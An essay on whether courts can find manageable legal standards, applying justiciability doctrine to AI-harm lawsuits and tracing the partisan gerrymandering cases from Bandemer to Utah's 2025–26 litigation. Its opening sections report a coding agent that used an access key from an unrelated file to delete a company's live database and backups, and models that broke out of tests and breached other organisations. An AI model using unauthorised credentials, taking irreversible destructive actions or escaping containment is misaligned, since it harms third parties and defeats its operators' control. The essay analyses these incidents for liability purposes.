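# Could courts find manageable standards for claims that AI systems behaved wrongly?

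## When a claim is fit for a court to decide

A judicially manageable standard is a legal test that courts can understand, apply consistently and use to fashion a remedy. Federal courts in the United States sometimes dismiss a claim because they can find no such test, even when they suspect that somebody broke the law. The best-known example is *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the Supreme Court barred federal courts from hearing claims of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. People harmed by AI systems are now suing, and because the law that applies to them is young and vague in places, courts might turn their claims away for the same reason.

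An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other computer systems with little supervision, could delete the business records of a firm that never hired it. Something close to this happened in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software of PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental firms. After running into a credential problem, the agent found a digital access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete data at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. The data turned out to be the live database, and the backups were deleted too. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car. Railway says it restored the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, contacted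 lawyers.

Suppose one of those rental firms sues, and its bookings never came back. The judge needs a plaintiff with a real loss, a rule for telling lawful conduct from unlawful, evidence that bears on the rule, and something useful to order. A claim can meet these requirements even when it is uncertain who should win. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests in the summer of 2026 and breached other organisations, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that no one can yet say who is liable. That may well be right, but courts fairly often decide questions of liability for the first time, and the fact that a question is open does not bar a court from answering it.

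### Justiciability and standing

Lawyers call a claim justiciable when it is fit for a court to decide, rather than one left to other branches of government. In the federal courts, this requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which extends the judicial power to "cases" and "controversies". Over the past century, the Supreme Court has derived several rules from those two words.

To have standing, a plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury of their own, which the defendant's conduct caused and a favourable ruling can redress (Gentithes 2026, *Activist Judicial Restraints*). *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites a federal appeals court as holding that even an "identifiable trifle" is enough injury. A rental firm that lost a weekend's bookings would have little trouble showing standing.

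A firm has a harder case if its records are intact and it sues because the same agent might delete them next month. Federal courts have ruled both ways on whether such a risk is enough to sue. One appeals court denied standing over a product defect because the danger might never arise, while another let plaintiffs sue a toy manufacturer over a future danger to children. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) but not a suit for damages alone.

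Gentithes sees a further obstacle in *United States v. Texas* (2023), where the Supreme Court looked for a history of courts hearing the type of dispute in question. Gentithes names AI among the new subjects on which claims could fail because no such history exists. The worry seems overdone for the rental firm, because it lost money, and Gentithes's main complaint about standing law is that it favours money over interests that are harder to price. Someone whom a chatbot deceived without causing a financial loss has more reason to worry.

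A case is moot when events have left the court nothing to remedy, and unripe when the harm depends on things that may never happen. Railway's recovery of the data would not make the case moot if the rental firm had lost customers in the meantime.

### The six factors of *Baker v. Carr*

The political question doctrine concerns the issue in dispute, whoever brings it. Under the doctrine, federal courts decline issues that belong to the elected branches or that no legal standard can resolve. Its canonical statement comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a challenge to a Tennessee statute of 1901 that divided seats in the state legislature among 95 counties. By six votes to two, as the text in Oregon State University's *Political Question Doctrine* records, the Supreme Court held that the courts could hear it. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion listed six features, at least one of which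 stands out in any case that raises a political question:

1. The text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch of government.
2. Courts lack "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it.
3. Nobody could decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind that clearly is not for judges.
4. A court could not decide it independently without disrespect to the other branches.
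5. There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made, without questioning it.
6. Conflicting answers from different branches could cause embarrassment.

The case itself shows that the list should not be read too broadly. It was about politics, and nobody was sure how a court would grant relief, but UMKC School of Law's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power* points out that the Court treated neither fact as a reason to refuse the case.

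The last four factors have since faded. By *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) the Court was describing the doctrine in terms of the first two alone, and in most of its own refusals the first did the main work, with the absence of standards as support. *Rucho* reversed that emphasis. Gentithes argues that manageability has now become a separate hurdle for every constitutional claim, which may overstate a trend, though the lower federal courts certainly use it. Gentithes cites a study by Curtis Bradley and Eric Posner of 1,200 lower-court cases from 1962 to 2022 that mentioned the political question doctrine. Courts dismissed more than half of a random sample on that ground, and more than half of those dismissals rested on factors such as missing standards or the need for a policy choice. The dismissed cases included employment disputes and nuisance claims. (The sample contains only cases in which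 somebody raised the doctrine, so the figures give no idea how often an ordinary plaintiff runs into it.)

Brennan's second factor requires a standard to be both "discoverable," meaning it has some connection with the legal wrong, and "manageable," meaning it is workable in court. A rule that made a company liable whenever its agent sent more than a thousand commands a minute would be manageable, since any judge could apply it, but it would have almost nothing to do with whether the company wronged the rental firm.

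The first factor on the list does not block the deletion claim, because the Constitution does not assign lost car bookings to Congress or the President. The third does not block it either. A defendant could argue that deciding how much safety to demand of AI agents, when more safety means slower and more expensive products, is a policy choice. In the ordinary sense it is, but courts make choices of that sort whenever they judge the design of a car or a ladder. The second factor is harder to apply, because it is difficult to say what makes a standard manageable.

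### What makes a standard manageable

The Supreme Court has never defined "judicially manageable standards." In *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning* (2006), Richard Fallon inferred from the Justices' opinions the qualities they seem to look for in a test. Fallon found that a test must be intelligible, and that the Justices then make an open-ended judgment about whether it has enough of four practical qualities, each of which is a matter of degree.

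People disagree about which legal standards are intelligible. Many constitutional tests depend on what a legislature intended, and critics reply that a body with many members has no single intention. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in a similar way to weighing a state's interests against the nation's in commerce cases, which he likened to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The objection about intention would be stronger against a rule that made liability depend on whether an AI agent *meant* to destroy the records. When asked to explain itself, the PocketOS agent produced an admission that it had guessed instead of verifying. As Live Science notes, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, so the admission is poor evidence of a state of mind. A rule about what Anthropic or PocketOS should have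 done would not require a court to decide what the agent intended.

Fallon says a test has analytical bite when it supplies criteria for drawing the distinctions it calls for. The Supreme Court once separated activities with "direct" effects on interstate commerce from activities with "indirect" ones. There were clear examples of each, but nobody could sort the many cases in between except arbitrarily, and by the late 1930s a majority of the Justices had concluded that the Court should abandon the distinction. Being hard to apply is a lesser fault, because competent people can still reach right answers with a hard test. For AI claims, a distinction between what an agent does "autonomously" and what it does "on instructions" looks vulnerable to the same problem as the commerce test. Both labels fit what PocketOS's agent did when it deleted the database, because it was working on an assigned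 task but nobody had told it to delete anything.

A manageable test need not be precise. Fallon illustrates this with two traffic laws. "No driving over sixty-five miles per hour" is a rule, and a court needs only the driver's speed to apply it. "No driving at unreasonably unsafe speeds" is what lawyers call a standard in the narrow sense. Applying it takes judgment, because sixty may be harmless on a dry, empty road and reckless in fog. Yet people who know the road, the weather and the traffic will usually agree on whether a driver was going too fast. A test can be manageable despite some doubtful cases, and constitutional law has many tests just as loose, including several that depend on the "totality of the circumstances".

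According to Fallon, whether judges accept a vague test depends mostly on whether they expect lower courts to apply it predictably and consistently. That depends heavily on whether people already agree about the underlying norm. Courts apply "fair play and substantial justice" without much trouble when they decide whether a defendant must answer a suit in a distant state, but the Justices who refused the gerrymandering claims thought that no comparable agreement existed about fair districts. The deletion claim falls somewhere between these two. Almost everyone accepts that a business should not wreck a stranger's records, but people agree far less about how many checks a company should put between an agent and a destructive command. Drawing on the legal scholar Richard Pildes, Fallon adds that consistency among judges matters less when the people subject to a vague rule keep well clear of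 the line. Pildes thought that cautious politicians had done so with the limits on race in districting. Companies with insurers and legal departments might do the same.

Courts must also be able to find the facts. During the Vietnam War, federal judges refused to decide whether a particular operation was an unlawful "escalation" because they were thousands of miles from the fighting and lacked military knowledge and vital information. They usually added that Congress and the President were better placed to judge. The PocketOS facts are more familiar to courts. Logs may show which key the agent used and when, and engineers can testify about whether the host asked for confirmation (according to Crane, it did not). It is much harder to explain why the model produced that command. Whether a court needs that explanation depends on the legal test, which is a reason to prefer tests that don't require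 it.

Two cases show how much the remedy can matter. After members of the Ohio National Guard killed several people at Kent State University, one group of plaintiffs asked for an order changing how the Guard organised and supervised its troops. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) the Supreme Court ordered dismissal, and Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed how little competence judges have to design such a remedy. In *Scheuer v. Rhodes*, which arose from the same shootings, the plaintiffs wanted damages, and the Court saw no justiciability problem. The rental firm's claim for the value of its lost bookings is like the claims in *Scheuer*. If the firm asked a judge to supervise the retraining of Claude, its claim would be much closer to the one in *Gilligan*. Even then, a court would not automatically dismiss it, because judges often rule on the violation first and struggle with the remedy afterwards.

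Fallon's last criterion is whether the benefits of letting courts decide a claim outweigh the harms. The bite and predictability required vary by claim, and courts will tolerate a vaguer test where the right at stake is clear and important. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), a gerrymandering case that came before *Rucho*, Scalia's opinion ended by weighing the good that judicial review might do against delay, uncertainty and partisan hostility towards the courts. Fallon (2005), in a lecture at Harvard, reduced the inquiry to one question: "Is it worth it, all things considered?" The answer is fairly plainly yes for an award of damages over deleted bookings, because the case does not draw a judge into a contest between political parties and the rental firm cannot recover its losses through elections. A request to block a model's release nationwide would be a closer call.

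Fallon points out that the demand for manageable standards might fail its own test. Lawyers make this demand to limit judges' discretion, but "is it worth it?" leaves judges about as much discretion as any test they have rejected. Fallon responds that the demand applies to tests for deciding particular cases, not to the process by which the Supreme Court decides whether such a test exists. That removes the contradiction, but judges still have that discretion.

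Critics suspect that politics influences whether courts find a claim fit to decide. Gentithes counted 58 justiciability decisions of the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts, up to the fall of 2025, and reports that the Court reversed a liberal result from the court below in 53.45% of them and a conservative result in 17.24%. Much of that gap arises because both percentages are shares of all 58 cases, and lower courts had reached liberal results in 42 of them. The Court reversed 31 of those 42 liberal results (74%) and 10 of the 16 conservative ones (63%). With so few cases, the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. The count also relies on database codes for standing and mootness, so it is at best indirect evidence about manageability.

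Fallon's more useful point for new kinds of harm is that courts usually make manageable standards rather than find them ready-made. The rule that a president must be at least thirty-five needs no elaboration, but "equal protection of the laws" needs a great deal, and the Supreme Court has supplied layers of tests that appear nowhere in the text. Those tests need only approximate the meaning of the norm behind them. All nine Justices in *Vieth* assumed that devising such tests, where possible, was part of their job. So when a court says that no manageable standard exists, it is partly reporting its own, sometimes forgivable, failure to devise one. The lack of a test for rogue coding agents in the law reports therefore does little to show that courts couldn't develop one.

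### Negligence and defective design

Judges developed standards for injury claims long ago. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts to govern the most advanced AI systems for now, because they face so little regulation before release. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award compensation, and common law is law that judges develop case by case.

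The main tort is negligence, which Lawfare calls a "fault-based theory". Under it, people and companies must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care when they owed a duty to do so. The plaintiff has to prove every element.

| Element | The question in the deletion case | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant owe any care to a firm with which it had no contract? | Judge |
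| Breach | Did the defendant do less than a reasonable company would have done? | Jury |
| Factual cause | Would the records have survived if the defendant had taken care? | Jury |
| Proximate cause | Is the loss closely enough connected with the carelessness, given what others did in between? | Jury, within legal limits |
| Damage | What did the rental firm lose? | Jury |

A judge can take any of the jury's questions away if reasonable jurors could reach only one answer.

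Breach is the "unreasonably unsafe speeds" test applied to a company instead of a driver. American courts have applied this test for generations, which is strong evidence that a test this vague can be manageable. The evidence is not quite conclusive for AI, because jurors have driven cars but very few have decided what permissions to give a software agent, so their shared sense of what is reasonable may be weaker. Two juries may also disagree on identical facts. This matters less in tort law than in constitutional law, because a verdict binds the parties to one case, while a constitutional ruling can redraw a state's electoral map.

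The rental firm's greatest risk is probably on the question of duty. Courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physically injuring other people. They are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial, partly because financial losses spread from an accident with no natural stopping point. This is also a concern about manageability, although courts would not use that word.

In a design-defect claim, which is a type of product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that its design made it unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant's hands, and that the design caused the injury. In many states the plaintiff proves the danger by pointing to a safer design that was feasible at reasonable cost, and the rental firm might point to a coding agent that stops and asks before any irreversible deletion. Some courts let the jury consider instead whether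 the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Product liability is nominally strict, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, but comparing a design with a safer alternative comes close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. The judge decides whether software counts as a "product", and courts have disagreed on this. The jury normally decides whether the design was defective. Product liability generally covers injury to people and to property other than the product itself, so the rental firm would also have to persuade the judge that its bookings are property.

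It also has to choose whom to sue. Anthropic is the developer, the company that trained and released the model. PocketOS is a deployer, because it put the system to use in its business. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions, here presumably somebody at PocketOS, though the user of a public chatbot may be anyone. The maker of Cursor is harder to classify, because it built a tool around another company's model and made design choices of its own. Railway supplied no AI but ran the system that, on Crane's account, accepted the deletion without confirmation. Each of them could have taken a different precaution, so a court has to apply the reasonable-care test to each one separately. In many states the jury can then divide the blame by percentages. Under AB 316, a 2025 California statute, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy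 alone as a defence.

### Federal and state courts

Article III binds only the federal courts. According to Justia's *Substantial Interest*, the federal rules of standing "have no direct application" to suits in state courts. This matters for AI because state courts make most of the law of injuries and hear many of the suits. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in April 2026, the plaintiff pleads negligence, design defect and failure to warn. Watwe reports in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* that Doe wants punitive damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. The injunction may trouble a judge for the reasons that troubled the Court in *Gilligan*, but Article III gives a California judge no ground for refusing it.

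State courts have limits under their own constitutions and precedents. They frequently adopt the federal doctrines although nothing obliges them to, according to the Federalist Society's *Standing Doctrine and Original Meaning at the Alabama Supreme Court* (2024). In *A Survey of Constitutional Standing in State Courts*, which covers the fifty states and the District of Columbia, Sassman asks why they would, given that state courts have general jurisdiction and play a different role from federal ones. A plaintiff therefore has to check the rule state by state.

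The two systems also overlap. A federal court can hear an injury claim under state law when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, and a defendant can often move such a case from state court to federal court. The federal judge then applies the state's negligence law but still requires Article III standing. If standing is missing, a case that began in state court normally goes back there. The US Supreme Court can also review some state court cases that could not have begun in federal court. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), a dispute over mineral leases on Arizona state land, the plaintiffs would have lacked standing in federal court, but the Arizona courts decided their case. The Supreme Court held that it could review the judgment because the judgment itself had injured the companies that lost.

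## The search for a gerrymandering standard

The Supreme Court looked for a manageable test for partisan gerrymandering for more than thirty years before it gave up in *Rucho*. The two basic techniques for hurting a party are "packing" its supporters into a few districts, which they win by far more than they need, and "cracking" them across many districts, so that they fall short of a majority in each. Judges can usually recognise both. But most Justices have accepted that legislators may seek some advantage for their own party when drawing districts, so a court needs a way to decide when they have gone too far.

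### From *Bandemer* to *Vieth*

In *Davis v. Bandemer* (1986), Indiana Democrats lost a challenge to a map that Republicans had drawn. Under that map, Democrats won about 52% of the vote for the state's lower house in 1982 but only 43 of its 100 seats. As Chief Justice John Roberts recounted in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a majority of the Court agreed that judges could hear the claim, but no majority agreed on how to decide it. Four Justices wanted proof of both intentional discrimination against a political group and an actual discriminatory effect. Two would have asked whether somebody had distorted the boundaries deliberately and arbitrarily for illegitimate ends. The other three saw no manageable standard.

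Lower courts mostly applied the four-Justice test, and they had the most trouble with its requirement of an effect. Plaintiffs had to show that the map would "consistently degrade" their influence on politics. One lopsided election was not enough, but nobody knew how many would be, or what would count besides lost seats. Over the next eighteen years, plaintiffs almost never won.

In *Vieth*, a challenge to Pennsylvania's congressional map, Scalia wrote for four Justices who took that record as proof that the search had failed. They would have closed the federal courts to these claims. The four dissenters answered with three tests:

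- Justice John Paul Stevens would have examined one district at a time and struck it down if partisanship had dictated its lines and no neutral principle could explain them.
- Justice David Souter wanted a voter to identify a political group, show that the district ignored traditional principles such as compactness, link those departures to where the group's members lived, offer a better district, and prove that the mapmakers meant to pack or crack the group. The state could then try to justify itself.
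- Justice Stephen Breyer looked for entrenchment. In Breyer's plainest example, a party twice wins most of the votes, twice fails to win most of the seats, and nothing neutral accounts for it.

Courts could apply most of Breyer's example with simple arithmetic, but it would miss many gerrymanders because it protects only majorities. It would not cover North Carolina in 2016, for instance, where Republicans won 53% of the congressional vote and took 10 of 13 seats. Scalia argued that three tests from four dissenters showed there was no standard to find, but judges often disagree about which of several workable tests is best. A more serious problem was that the dissenters were measuring different injuries. Stevens cared about the motive behind a district, Souter about the weight of a voter's ballot, and Breyer about who controlled the legislature, so they had no common baseline against which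 to measure the alleged wrong.

Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote to dismiss *Vieth* but would not rule out every future claim. He saw no neutral principles for drawing boundaries and no rules to confine judges, but he thought a standard might emerge in another case, perhaps with help from the computer technology that was also making gerrymanders more effective. For the next fourteen years, the lawyers and political scientists who worked on a standard wrote mainly to persuade Kennedy.

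Some political scientists proposed "partisan symmetry" to Justice Kennedy in *LULAC v. Perry* (2006), after Texas redrew its districts in the middle of a decade. A map is symmetric if either party would win the same number of seats with the same share of the vote. Testing this requires estimating the results of an election that never took place, and Kennedy was wary of striking down a map over unfair results in "a hypothetical state of affairs".

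### The efficiency gap

A later proposal used the votes that people had actually cast. In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), Democratic voters challenged a map for Wisconsin's State Assembly under which Republicans had won 60 of 99 seats with 48.6% of the vote. They relied heavily on the efficiency gap, a measure that the political scientist Eric McGhee and the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos had developed. Packing and cracking both work by making the other side waste votes. Wasted votes are all those for a losing candidate, plus any for a winner beyond the half needed to win. (Strictly a winner needs one more than half, but the usual formula ignores this.) The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes:

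$$\text{efficiency gap} = \frac{\text{B's wasted votes} - \text{A's wasted votes}}{\text{all votes cast}}$$

Take a state with five districts of 100 voters each.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 240 | 260 | 40 | 210 |

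The gap is (210 − 40) / 500, or 34% in A's favour. A won four of the five seats with 48% of the vote.

When turnout is the same in every district, the formula equals A's share of the seats minus 50%, minus twice the amount by which A's share of the vote exceeds 50%. Here that gives 30 − 2 × (−2) = 34. A map therefore scores zero only if each extra point of the vote brings a party two extra points of seats, so a party with 60% of the vote should have 70% of the seats. That may be a reasonable description of how district elections work, but using it to define fairness is a choice that the Constitution does not prescribe.

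The number can also be very unstable. If six voters in each of the five districts switch from A to B, A loses every seat and the gap is again 34%, this time in B's favour, even though the boundaries have not changed. A judge who looked only at the score would call the same map a gerrymander for A in one year and for B in the next. Real states rarely have so many closely balanced districts. Supporters of the measure also recommend checking how it responds to plausible swings, but that check again requires the court to consider hypothetical elections.

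Geography causes a different problem for the efficiency gap. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, compared Massachusetts with Maryland. Republicans get about 35% of the statewide vote in both. In Massachusetts they are spread so evenly that ordinary districts elect only Democrats, while in Maryland they cluster in two corners of the state, and Democrats had to redraw a district drastically to hold them to one seat in eight. Kagan was discussing proportional representation, but her comparison also illustrates the problem with the efficiency gap. On the simplified formula, Massachusetts scores 20% and Maryland 7.5%, so the state Kagan used as her example without gerrymandering gets the worse score.

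The Court never ruled on whether these faults were fatal. It held in *Gill* that voters who claim their votes were diluted must live in a packed or cracked district to have standing, whereas the efficiency gap measures how a party does across a whole state. The Court gave the plaintiffs another chance to prove standing. Kennedy announced his retirement the same month.

### Thousands of alternative maps

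Roberts called both redistricting plans in *Rucho* highly partisan "by any measure". North Carolina's Republican leaders told their mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones. One of them said they chose ten because eleven did not seem possible. In the companion case from Maryland, Democrats needed to remove about 10,000 people from the Sixth District to equalise populations. They moved roughly 360,000 out and 350,000 in, and took the seat from the Republicans.

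To show the effect of their state's map, the North Carolina plaintiffs used ensembles, which are large collections of alternative maps drawn by computer. Kagan set out the method:

1. Give the computer the state's geography and its declared criteria for districts, such as compactness, and leave out partisan advantage.
2. Generate a large number of maps at random within those limits.
3. For each map, add up real precinct votes from past elections and count the seats that each party would have won.
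4. Line the maps up from the most Republican to the most Democratic and see where the state's own map falls.

One expert drew 3,000 maps using the legislature's criteria and tested them on the same composite of seven elections Hofeller had used. All of them would have produced at least one more Democratic seat than the state's map, and 77% would have produced three or four more. A second expert drew 24,518 maps using more generic criteria. Over 99% of those would have produced at least one more Democratic seat, and over 70% would have produced two or three more.

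This deals with the Massachusetts problem. If a party's voters crowd into cities, they do so in every simulated map, so the comparison accounts for the crowding. But a computer can draw only a tiny sample of the possible maps, and the sample depends on how someone translated phrases like "keep communities together" into code. If a map is the worst of 3,001, it would be very surprising if the mapmakers had followed only the rules in the program, but that does not mean there is one chance in 3,001 that they were innocent. In North Carolina, the two experts used different rules and got much the same answer, which is good reason to think that the result did not come from one expert's coding.

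### Roberts's objections and Kagan's reply

The Court held, five to four, that no federal court could hear such claims. Roberts gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

Roberts thought that gerrymandering claims always rest on a feeling that parties deserve seats in rough proportion to their votes. The Constitution has never guaranteed this. Many early states elected their whole congressional delegation statewide, and in 1840 the Whigs of Alabama won 43% of the vote and no seats. Without proportionality as a baseline, judges would have to choose among other ideas of fairness. They could aim for more competitive districts, a suitable number of safe seats for each party, or adherence to traditional criteria such as keeping counties whole. These aims conflict. If every district is competitive, a party with a small statewide lead can sweep the legislature.

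Kagan replied that the lower courts had used the state's own criteria, not an ideal of their choosing, to work out what the state would have done if its politicians had not sought partisan gain, and had compared that with what it did. Roberts answered that the baseline would then change from state to state and year to year, and that the gerrymanderers would be writing it. Kagan regarded the variation as an advantage, because it kept judges' preferences out of the analysis. But the worry about who writes the criteria is a real one, because a legislature could list "protect incumbents" among its aims and so carry the last decade's gerrymander into every simulated map. The choice of criteria made little difference in North Carolina, where generic ones led to the same conclusion. Kagan seems to have the stronger argument, at least for extreme maps.

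Kagan had more difficulty with the threshold, the point at which a departure from the baseline becomes unlawful. Roberts asked whether a map could be twenty per cent away from the median map, or forty, or sixty. Kagan first answered "This much is too much", meaning that a map more skewed than all 3,000 alternatives is unlawful wherever the line falls. Roberts complained that this did not even attempt to state a rule. He was right in a sense, but courts often decide a flagrant case and leave the exact line for later. Kagan's fallback was the lower courts' general test. Plaintiffs must prove that the mapmakers' predominant purpose was to entrench their party and that the map substantially dilutes votes, and the state may then offer a legitimate explanation. The majority saw partisan advantage as a lawful purpose, and Roberts did not accept that a lawful purpose becomes unlawful when it predominates.

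Kagan also pointed out that judges decide what is "substantial" all the time in other areas of law. Roberts agreed, but wrote that in those areas a constitutional provision, a statute or the common law usually guides the judge, and common experience gives content to a phrase like "substantial risk". He found no comparable guidance for judging partisan fairness. The common law does guide judges in negligence cases, so *Rucho* gives them no reason to dismiss a negligence claim about an AI system merely because it depends on a question of degree.

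Roberts also doubted that judges could predict elections. The North Carolina trial court had required proof that the dilution would probably last, and so strongly that a winning candidate could ignore the other party's voters. Judges would have to predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, or, as Roberts put it, "beat the point spread". Forecasts had gone wrong in both of the Court's leading cases. Indiana's Democrats gained seats in the state House within months of losing *Bandemer*, tied the chamber two years later and won control of it in 1990. Pennsylvania's Democrats held 7 of the state's 19 seats in Congress when they lost *Vieth*, and two years later they held 11. Kagan responded that politicians stake their careers on the same data that the experts used. She argued that better data had made gerrymanders unlikely to fail, and noted that Maryland's redrawn Sixth District had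 elected a Democrat four times in a row, including in 2014, a very good year for Republicans.

The plaintiffs had a precedent in one person, one vote, the rule that districts must have roughly equal populations. Courts have enforced it since the 1960s, and it also reshapes political maps. Roberts replied that the rule is easy to administer "as a matter of math". Equal population is the baseline, and anyone can measure how far a district departs from it. The rule also gives a right to each person, while the gerrymandering claim is about how a party fares. Racial gerrymandering claims are also easier to judge, because a court can order a state to stop sorting voters by race, but nobody was asking courts to end all partisanship in districting.

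The majority and the dissent in *Rucho* could both see how far North Carolina's map was from the alternatives. The majority objected that the federal Constitution contains no norm for judging that distance, so better statistics would probably not have changed the result. It accepted that other law could supply one. Roberts mentioned Florida, whose supreme court had struck down a congressional map in 2015 under a state constitutional amendment against partisan line-drawing. Kagan, dissenting, asked what state judges knew that federal judges did not. Pennsylvania's supreme court had struck down a congressional map in 2018 under a clause that says little more than that elections "shall be free and equal".

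### State courts go their own way

In 2018, the Pennsylvania court struck down a map on which Democrats had won 5 of 18 seats in three successive elections, with between 45% and 51% of the vote. It then imposed its own map. When the governor and legislature deadlocked over new districts in 2022, the court chose the congressional map and took partisan fairness into account. The 2018 ruling still appears to be the law there.

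North Carolina's supreme court reversed itself on partisan gerrymandering within fifteen months. In February 2022 it held by four votes to three that the state constitution forbids extreme partisan gerrymanders, and suggested that a map might be presumptively lawful with an efficiency gap below 7% or a mean-median difference of 1% or less. (The mean-median difference is the gap between a party's average share of the vote across districts and its share in the middle district.) In November 2022, voters replaced the court's Democratic majority with a Republican one. The new majority reheard the case and in April 2023 decided, by five to two, that such claims are not justiciable under the same constitution. The reversal makes Fallon's hope that judges will apply a vague test predictably look optimistic, although the court might have reversed itself just as quickly if the test had been precise.

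The 2023 decision still appears to control in late 2026, and mapmakers have adapted to it. Cooper, in *Last Week in Redistricting*, describes *Williams v. Hall*, in which voters challenged North Carolina's 2023 maps in federal court as racial gerrymanders. The state replied that it had drawn the lines for partisan gain and that race had played no part. Three federal judges unanimously let the maps stand. California had a similar case over Proposition 50, a map that voters approved in November 2025. Judge Josephine Staton (2026), in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, wrote that everyone agreed the map would probably flip five seats to the Democrats. The court refused to block the map after finding that it was "a political gerrymander" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Under Kagan's test, that finding would have done much to prove the plaintiffs' case, but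 in federal court it now helps the defence.

New Mexico's supreme court adopted Kagan's test in 2023, and the first result suggests that courts applying it will not strike down every partisan map. The trial judge found that Democratic legislators had meant to entrench their party and had diluted Republican votes, but upheld the map because the district in question was still competitive. The supreme court affirmed.

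### Utah's argument over the tests

Utah has had the most detailed dispute over statistics. In 2018 its voters passed Proposition 4, which bans maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party and requires the best available statistical methods, including measures of partisan symmetry. The legislature repealed the law in 2020 and drew a map on which Republicans won all four congressional seats in 2022 and 2024. In 2024 it proposed a constitutional amendment to let it rewrite voters' initiatives, but, according to Loyola Law School, the courts voided the vote because the ballot language was misleading. A trial judge, Dianna Gibson, restored Proposition 4 in August 2025. That October the legislature enacted a replacement map, Map C, and a statute that fixed the tests for partisan favouritism in advance.

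The statute's main test was partisan bias. The test took each party's share of the vote in each proposed district, based on recent statewide elections, and shifted every district by the same amount until the statewide vote was tied. A map failed if the parties would not win equal numbers of seats in that hypothetical election. It also failed if its mean-median difference was above 2%.

In a one-party state, both tests produce what scholars call the "Utah paradox", even though they sound neutral. This table illustrates the paradox with invented vote shares.

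| | Map with one Democratic district | Map with no Democratic district |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share in each district | 60, 28, 27, 25 | 40, 38, 31, 31 |
| Seats that Democrats win | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Shares after adding 15 points to tie the state | 75, 43, 42, 40 | 55, 53, 46, 46 |
| Seats that Democrats win in the imaginary tie | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Partisan bias test | Fails, as unfair to Democrats | Passes |
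| Mean-median difference | 7.5 points (fails) | 0.5 points (passes) |

Democrats average 35% of the vote on both maps. The map that gives them a seat fails the tests as unfair to them, while the map that gives them none passes.

In *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, Gibson (2025) blocked the statute and Map C in November 2025. One of the two scholars who devised the partisan bias test had warned against using it where elections are uncompetitive, and Democrats had not won a majority of Utah's congressional vote in 35 years. The political scientist Jowei Chen, who had also drawn the 3,000 maps in *Rucho*, produced 10,000 neutral maps for Utah, and only six met the 2% limit. Map C was more Republican than over 99% of the maps expected from a neutral process. Even the legislature's experts gave the statute's approach little support. Jonathan Katz conceded that sound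 political science does not use knife-edge thresholds, and Michael Barber had written that the right way was to use several measures, compare them with those of neutral maps and read them together.

The legislature's tests were manageable in the narrow sense that two judges with the same data would always reach the same result, but that result would usually be wrong. Ensembles need scrutiny too. Barber programmed one to keep counties whole but excluded Salt Lake County, where most of Utah's Democrats live, from the definition of a county. Gibson relied on Chen's ensemble instead, after finding that no other ensemble followed Proposition 4's ranking of criteria.

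The state's deadline for a map expired that day, and Gibson adopted one the plaintiffs had submitted. The Utah Supreme Court dismissed the legislature's appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026), and a federal court also left the new districts in place, according to the League of Women Voters' *VICTORY* (2026). The state used them in the November midterms. The lawsuit continues. In July, the Utah Supreme Court let the plaintiffs bring an interim appeal in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature* (2026). By 4 December, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay*, an effort to repeal Proposition 4 had failed, and the justices were considering whether the legislature could send constitutional cases to three-judge panels.

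Democrats did well nationally in the midterms but won only one of Utah's four seats on the court's map. Schott (2026), in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, applied the precinct results to the maps that the court had rejected. On Map C, Democrats would have won two seats, by about 17 points each. In the past elections that Gibson considered, Map C's least Republican district had favoured Republicans by 12 points. Roth (2026), in *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats*, reached a similar conclusion from precinct data. Different districts would have attracted different candidates and campaigns, so nobody can be sure that Democrats would have won the second seat. Still, Kagan's confidence that modern mapmakers seldom make mistakes seems less justified than it did in 2019.

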